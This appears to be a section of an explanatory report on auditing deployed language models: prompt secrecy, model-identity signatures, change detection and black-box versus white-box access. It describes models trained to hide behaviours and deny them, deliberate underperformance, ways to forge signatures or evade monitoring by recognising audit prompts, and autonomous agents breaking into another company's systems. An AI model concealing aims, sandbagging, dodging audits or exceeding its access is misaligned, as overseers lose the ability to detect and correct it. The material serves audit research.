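The 2026 edition of OWASP's list extends the entry beyond system prompts. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the entry is now called "hidden context exposure" and covers any text the model receives but the user isn't meant to see. This could include documents that a search system adds to the prompt. The security company SecureFlag summarises the advice as designing every application as if outsiders can discover this text.

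### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

Operators have commercial reasons to keep their prompts private. Ye and colleagues point out that a system prompt can contain a company's knowledge of its field, its brand's tone and its rules for when the model should use other software. Two apps built on the same model may differ mainly in their prompts. A competitor doesn't need the prompt's exact wording to copy an app, so even an approximate reconstruction could do some damage.

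Operators may also worry that people who know the safety rules will find ways around them more easily. In an OWASP example, an attacker obtains a prompt that forbids certain actions and then gets the model to ignore it. Secrecy could delay such an attacker, but it can't be the main protection if attackers can discover the rules.

Users have reason to care about instructions that affect how far they can trust an answer. A developer who relies on the web development assistant would want to know that its prompt forbids it to admit ignorance. Inversion is a poor way to find this out, because it missed this rule. A user who wants the actual text generally depends on the operator to publish it.

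Some companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI began publishing the prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to one of them made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Publication lets outsiders look for instructions that cause such behaviour, although they still have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

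Anthropic and xAI lose little by publishing their prompts, because a rival who copied the prompts would still lack their models. A small company whose product is little more than a prompt for someone else's model has more to lose. It could still disclose the rules that affect users, such as what the assistant must refuse or whose products it must recommend, while keeping its detailed methods private.

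### Personal data in the prompt

Ye and colleagues list prompts worth protecting, including instructions for a mathematics tutor and requests that contain someone's fitness data, search history or shopping habits. The operator may lose customers if the tutor's instructions leak, but if fitness data leaks, the harm falls on a person who may not have known it was in a prompt.

The two cases also need different measures of success. A reconstruction with the same general effect as the original prompt could be enough to copy the tutor. It would usually expose a particular patient only if it contained a name or other identifying details, and a wrong detail could harm someone else.

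None of the three text-only studies measured how often their methods recovered names or other personal details. The 2023 logprob inverter used much more information and still recovered very few last names, so a name that never appears in the answer is probably hard to recover from text alone. If the answer repeats the name, anyone can read it there without an inverter. Zhang and colleagues advise users never to put confidential information in a prompt if they plan to make the output public.

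The risk is greater when the hidden text contains information about someone other than the user. A hospital's assistant might search its records and add a note about a patient, Anna Keller, to the prompt before answering a staff member's question. If that staff member has no right to see the note, keeping the assistant's instructions secret doesn't protect Keller's privacy. The hospital has to check permissions before the search returns the note. It could publish the standing instructions without revealing any patient's data, because the software adds patient notes separately for each question.

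## What outside auditors can establish about a served model

Customers usually have to trust a company's claim about which model it serves. The company could serve a cheaper version at busy times or retrain the model without telling anyone. Because a model's outputs contain traces of its weights, outsiders can sometimes check which model is answering and whether it has changed, often for less than a dollar. These checks provide much less information about the model's middle layers or the goals it has learned.

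### Identifying a model by its image

A model's logit vectors all lie in its image, the low-dimensional space that the output matrix defines. In the toy model with a hidden dimension of 2, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the first minus the second. The logits (1, 2, 3, −1) satisfy both equations, but if a provider secretly served another model that gave (1, 2, 4, 0), those logits would satisfy neither.

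Finlayson and colleagues tested this idea on Pythia, a family of open-weight models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. A logit vector from one copy of the 70-million-parameter model fitted only that copy's image, not those of the copies saved just before and after it. The auditor doesn't need to know the prompt, so a hidden system prompt doesn't prevent identification.

A mismatch doesn't clear a company suspected of misusing someone else's open-weight model, because even slight fine-tuning would change the image. A match can mislead too, because an image is easy to fake. Anyone who knows the toy model's two equations can choose any first two logits and calculate the rest, and the 2024 attacks showed that outsiders could learn the equivalent equations for a real model through its API.

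### The ellipse signature

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* proposes a check that is much harder to fake. Almost all current models normalise the hidden state just before the output matrix. RMSNorm, for example, divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries, which gives every hidden state the same length and so places them all on a sphere. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and applies the output matrix, which stretches and rotates the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse.

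Suppose a version of the toy model fixed the length of its hidden states at √5. Its first two logits are the two entries of the hidden state, so their squares must add up to 5. The logits (1, 2, 3, −1) pass this test. A forger who knew only the two linear equations might produce (3, 1, 4, 2), which satisfies both equations but fails the test because the squares of 3 and 1 add up to 10.

To check a real output, an auditor works backwards from the logprobs to the normalised hidden state and measures its length. The auditor needs the last layer's parameters and one token's full list of logprobs, but not the prompt or any other weights. The researchers tested this on outputs from four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, after adjusting the outputs to satisfy each other's linear equations. Each output was still several orders of magnitude closer to its own model's ellipse than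 to any of the others.

The only known way to forge such outputs is to work out the ellipse from genuine ones. An ellipse in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown values, so finding the ellipse of a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 takes about 8.4 million outputs, while finding its image takes about 4,096. If the API reveals only a few logprobs at a time, each output takes roughly d queries, and the total grows slightly faster than d³. The researchers estimated that this would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo, at September 2025 prices.

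The forger must then fit an ellipse to all these points, which takes time proportional to d⁶. The researchers did this for a model with one million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64, and the recovered values were close to the true ones. A rough extrapolation from such small cases suggests that the fit would take thousands of years on 64 processors for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. The protection therefore depends on how long the fit takes, and a faster method would weaken it.

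The paper describes a hypothetical law that would make providers share their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the logprobs against the provider's ellipse. But anyone who holds the ellipse can also forge logprobs, so both sides would have to trust the third party completely. The user would also need the logprobs, which chat users never see.

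A valid set of logprobs also doesn't prove that the model wrote the whole answer. Someone could collect genuine outputs for many different prompts and string together the ones whose most likely tokens spell out a chosen sentence. The paper suggests using an inverter to catch this, because each genuine list of logprobs contains traces of the text that came before it.

### Rankings instead of probabilities

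*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas et al., 2026) shows how to identify a model from its ranking of tokens from most to least likely, without their probabilities. In the toy model, where the first token can never rank at the top, only 8 of the 24 possible orders can occur. With a real vocabulary, the share of orders that can occur is so small that one full ranking almost always rules out every other model.

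Researchers took 100 rankings from a small Pythia model and checked whether other models could have produced them. None could, not even a copy that had received one more training update, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. Storing the weights at a lower precision also changes the signature completely, so a provider that did this only to save memory would fail the check.

"Unforgeable" here means only that someone who knew every ranking a model can produce would still find it very hard to construct another output matrix that allows the same rankings. The proof uses a known problem in geometry. In a model with a hidden dimension of 2, rotating the hidden state makes neighbouring tokens in the ranking swap places, which produces a sequence of orders. A fast way to forge rankings would also be a fast way to decide whether any matrix could produce a given sequence. That problem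 is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect a fast algorithm that handles every case.

This result covers only the worst case, and nobody knows how hard a typical case is. In a small experiment with 128 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64, attempts to fit a matrix to more than 50 rankings usually failed. Some attempts with 48 rankings succeeded, but the resulting matrices could not produce any of 2,000 other rankings from the original. The proof also covers only forged parameters. It is still unknown whether someone could invent a single ranking that passes the check, or a single output that lies on the ellipse.

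Commercial APIs typically list at most 20 tokens, which is too few for either the ellipse or the ranking check. Distinguishing one ranking by Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version's ranking took the top 2,481 tokens. Auditors without the provider's help therefore have to identify models from the text they generate. LLMmap, a tool that sends eight specially written questions, distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). The review also cites a comparison by Cai and others, who concluded that software-only methods do not reliably detect subtle model substitutions.

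### What kind of update was it?

An auditor who can obtain full logits at two different times can also make an informed guess about what the provider did in between. Finlayson and colleagues proposed this guide in 2024:

| What has changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor the image | No update |
| The logits but not the image | A different hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the output matrix alone |
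| The logits, and the image in only a few directions | A LoRA update |
| The logits and the whole image | Full fine-tuning |

A hidden prompt affects the hidden state but not the output matrix, so the logits change within the same image. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and adds the product of two small matrices to a large weight matrix. Finlayson and colleagues left efficient detection of LoRA updates to future work. A LoRA update would appear in the third row only if the developer applied it to the output matrix. Developers can apply LoRA to the attention layers alone, which puts the update in the second row. Replacing the model would also change the whole image.

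The first row is hard to establish because APIs often return slightly different logprobs for identical requests. Servers process requests in changing batches and on different machines, so an auditor needs a way to separate this noise from a real change.

### Tracking the logprobs of one token

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this with a one-letter prompt and a one-token answer. They send the prompt several times in each of two periods and record the logprobs the API returns for the most likely tokens. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token i's average logprobs in the two periods and n is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

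S = (|ā₁ − b̄₁| + … + |āₙ − b̄ₙ|) / n

Suppose the API returns logprobs for "noon" and "six", and the auditor asks three times in each period. The average for "noon" moves from −0.41 to −0.51 and the average for "six" from −1.41 to −1.21. The differences are 0.10 and 0.20, so S is 0.15.

To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor recalculates S for each of the 20 ways to divide the six responses into two groups of three. If the responses within each period were nearly identical, only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped reach 0.15, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, which is weak evidence. With ten responses in each period, as in the paper's experiments, there are 184,756 ways, so a real change can give a much smaller p-value.

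Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. The table compares their method with two others. AUC is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
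| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | Share of correct answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Wording of the answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap widely, so the accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain, but the difference in cost is very large. Logprob tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA updates, which change the weights much less, were hard for all three methods to detect.

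The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints (individual models at particular providers) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of these involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. They asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

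The live tests were much less sensitive than the laboratory ones. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S was above 1 and far above its recent average. An S of 1 means the listed tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but many smaller updates could have gone unnoticed.

A provider could also evade the test by recognising the monitoring prompt and always answering it with the old model. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, which makes one-token checks there more expensive. The biggest obstacle is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned logprobs.

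### Comparing the text alone

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, need only written answers. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the open-weight model that the provider says it is running. The test then compares how similar the answers are within each group and between the groups:

distance = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

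Here p and p′ are two reference answers, q and q′ are two API answers, E means the average, and k measures how many positions have the same token in two answers. If answers within each group match in 60% of positions on average, but answers from different groups match in 50%, the distance is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. For two identical models, the distance would be close to zero.

With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it usually caught about three quarters of the altered models. The alterations included quantisation and watermarking, which are larger changes than most of those in Chauvin and colleagues' test. This difference probably explains the low AUC in Chauvin and colleagues' results. When Gao and colleagues swapped one model for another, the test always detected the swap, except for some pairs within the Llama family.

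"Model Equality Testing" (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 produced detectably different outputs from the weights Meta released. The 11 included all of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the authors did not share the work with any of the providers before publishing it.

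A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not that they are worse. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two versions was only moderately related to the difference in their scores. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method to unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models, and found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave measurably different answers from the official versions. According to the study, passing does not certify a reseller as honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

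A newer method makes frequent text-only checks cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. Suppose "noon" has a logit of 2.00 and "six" has 1.99. At a temperature of 0.01, the model picks "noon" 73% of the time. If an update swaps the two logits, that share falls to 27%, although each logit moved by only 0.01. The method was about as accurate as ones that use logprobs, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

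Such near ties are specific to each endpoint, so the auditor has to search for new ones every time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using the same ordinary prompts on every endpoint.

### Where outside checks stop

The image, the ellipse and the possible rankings depend only on the last layer. A provider could retrain every other layer, and perhaps add a harmful hidden behaviour, without failing any of these checks. Logprob tracking would probably detect the retraining, but it can't distinguish a harmful change from new safety training, a different system prompt or a move to other hardware. The auditor needs the provider's records to find the cause.

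Auditors also cannot extend the signature methods to the middle layers. Estimates of a model's size are rough and don't show how it reaches its answers. To find out whether a model has a hidden aim, auditors have to question it at length or get access to its hidden states.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that querying a model isn't enough for a thorough audit. A model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so auditors can prove that a failure exists by finding an example but can't prove its absence. They may easily miss a backdoor that only an unusual phrase activates. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the problem.

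With white-box access, which includes the weights and hidden states, auditors can also use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, or fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box access, auditors can only collect answers and check them for bias. If a classifier with access to the hidden states can't predict whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and internal test results.

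*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. Such access provides direct evidence about the system people use, works for any type of model and exposes fewer secrets. Casper and colleagues also accept that black-box tests are useful. The disagreement is about how much an auditor can conclude from those tests alone.

The best evidence on hidden aims comes from models in which researchers have planted them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests, and not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts for the agent,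 raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools helped with some models, but none did as well overall.

One model praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it and treated other people normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, the imagined users often said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

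These results show that white-box access doesn't automatically produce better audits, but they don't refute Casper and colleagues. The agent often misused its tools, so better investigators might get more from the hidden states. Two of the best black-box tools require control over the raw text the model receives, which a chat window does not allow. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the more effective of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than aims that develop gradually in training.

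Other experiments favour deeper access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and found that black-box audits mostly succeeded when a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). An auditor who relies on conversation is therefore most likely to miss biases that the model never states.

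Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that how much access helps an auditor depends on the question. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could see. More queries helped more than access to hidden layers when the auditor measured whether a classifier treats two groups differently, because the answer depends on the outputs. When the auditor tried to detect whether a provider had secretly substituted the response to a different input, the classifier's final yes-or-no answer was no better than chance (AUC 0.50), while the logit and the hidden layers each added some information.

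Goyal and colleagues tested detectors for lies by four large language models. Detectors trained on 3,000 labelled conversations without hidden states reached an AUC of 0.90, while those trained on 100 conversations with the last available hidden layer reached 0.92. Adding deeper layers made almost no difference. But the AUC of the detectors with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lies. For one new kind, detectors that used only text and logprobs did slightly better than those that also used hidden states. So an auditor with full access could still miss a model that lies in an unfamiliar way.

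### Who else can use the logprobs?

Logprobs would make many outside checks cheaper and more precise. They are also the raw material for reconstructing prompts and extracting the last layer, which gives providers a reason to withhold them. But the amount an auditor needs varies widely:

| Check | What the API must return | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Reconstruct the substance of some prompts |
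| Logprob tracking | 5 to 20 logprobs for one token | Very little with a trained inverter |
| Ranking signature | The order of up to about d tokens | Not tested for prompts; the last layer stays mostly hidden |
| Image or ellipse | Logprobs for at least d tokens | Reconstruct many short prompts and recover the last layer, up to the usual ambiguity |

The conflict is therefore serious for the image and the ellipse but mild for logprob tracking. If a model's weights are secret, returning no logprobs protects prompts only slightly better than returning five, and customers lose a very cheap way to notice changes to the model.

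Finlayson and colleagues suggest returning a ranking of about d tokens as a compromise. A full ranking leaks an approximate copy of the last layer, because tokens with similar vectors tend to move up and down together. For the small Pythia model, the top 370 tokens were enough to distinguish it from a close relative in half of the tests, while an attacker needed about 16,000 to recover the last layer with any useful accuracy. The shorter ranking would protect the weights, but the researchers did not test whether it reveals the prompt, which may matter more to users.

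The finding also weakens a defence from 2024. Replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens prevents the original attack, but banning the top token reveals the next one, so patient users could still learn the token ranking and an approximate last layer.

### Special access for auditors

Providers could instead reserve detailed access for approved auditors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places logprobs in a middle tier called grey-box access, between plain answers and full access to the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and that developers decide whether to grant more.

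The terms of an outside investigation can be restrictive. In a recent case, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

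Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors more access without letting them copy the model. An API could run an auditor's analysis on the hidden states and return only the results. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock model, then send them to the company to run on the real one. For the most sensitive work, they could visit a secure room at the company, as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Auditors who leak information could face penalties under contracts and professional rules, as financial auditors do.

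These arrangements need careful design, because auditors can combine some intermediate results to reconstruct the weights. They also don't work if companies can refuse. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations -- AISIs?* (2024) therefore proposes that governments set the level of access by law and require security clearances for auditors who see the internals of highly capable models.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors could sometimes use more queries or computing power instead of deeper access. Their fairness results support this, but in their lie-detection tests, thirty times as many conversations did not, on average, fully make up for the lack of access to a hidden layer.

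Auditors with full access to a model in a secure room still need to know whether the public is using the same model. They could use Model Equality Testing to compare answers from the copy they inspected with answers from the public API, and repeat the comparison after they leave. But a company that recognised their prompts could send those requests to the inspected copy and serve everyone else a different model.
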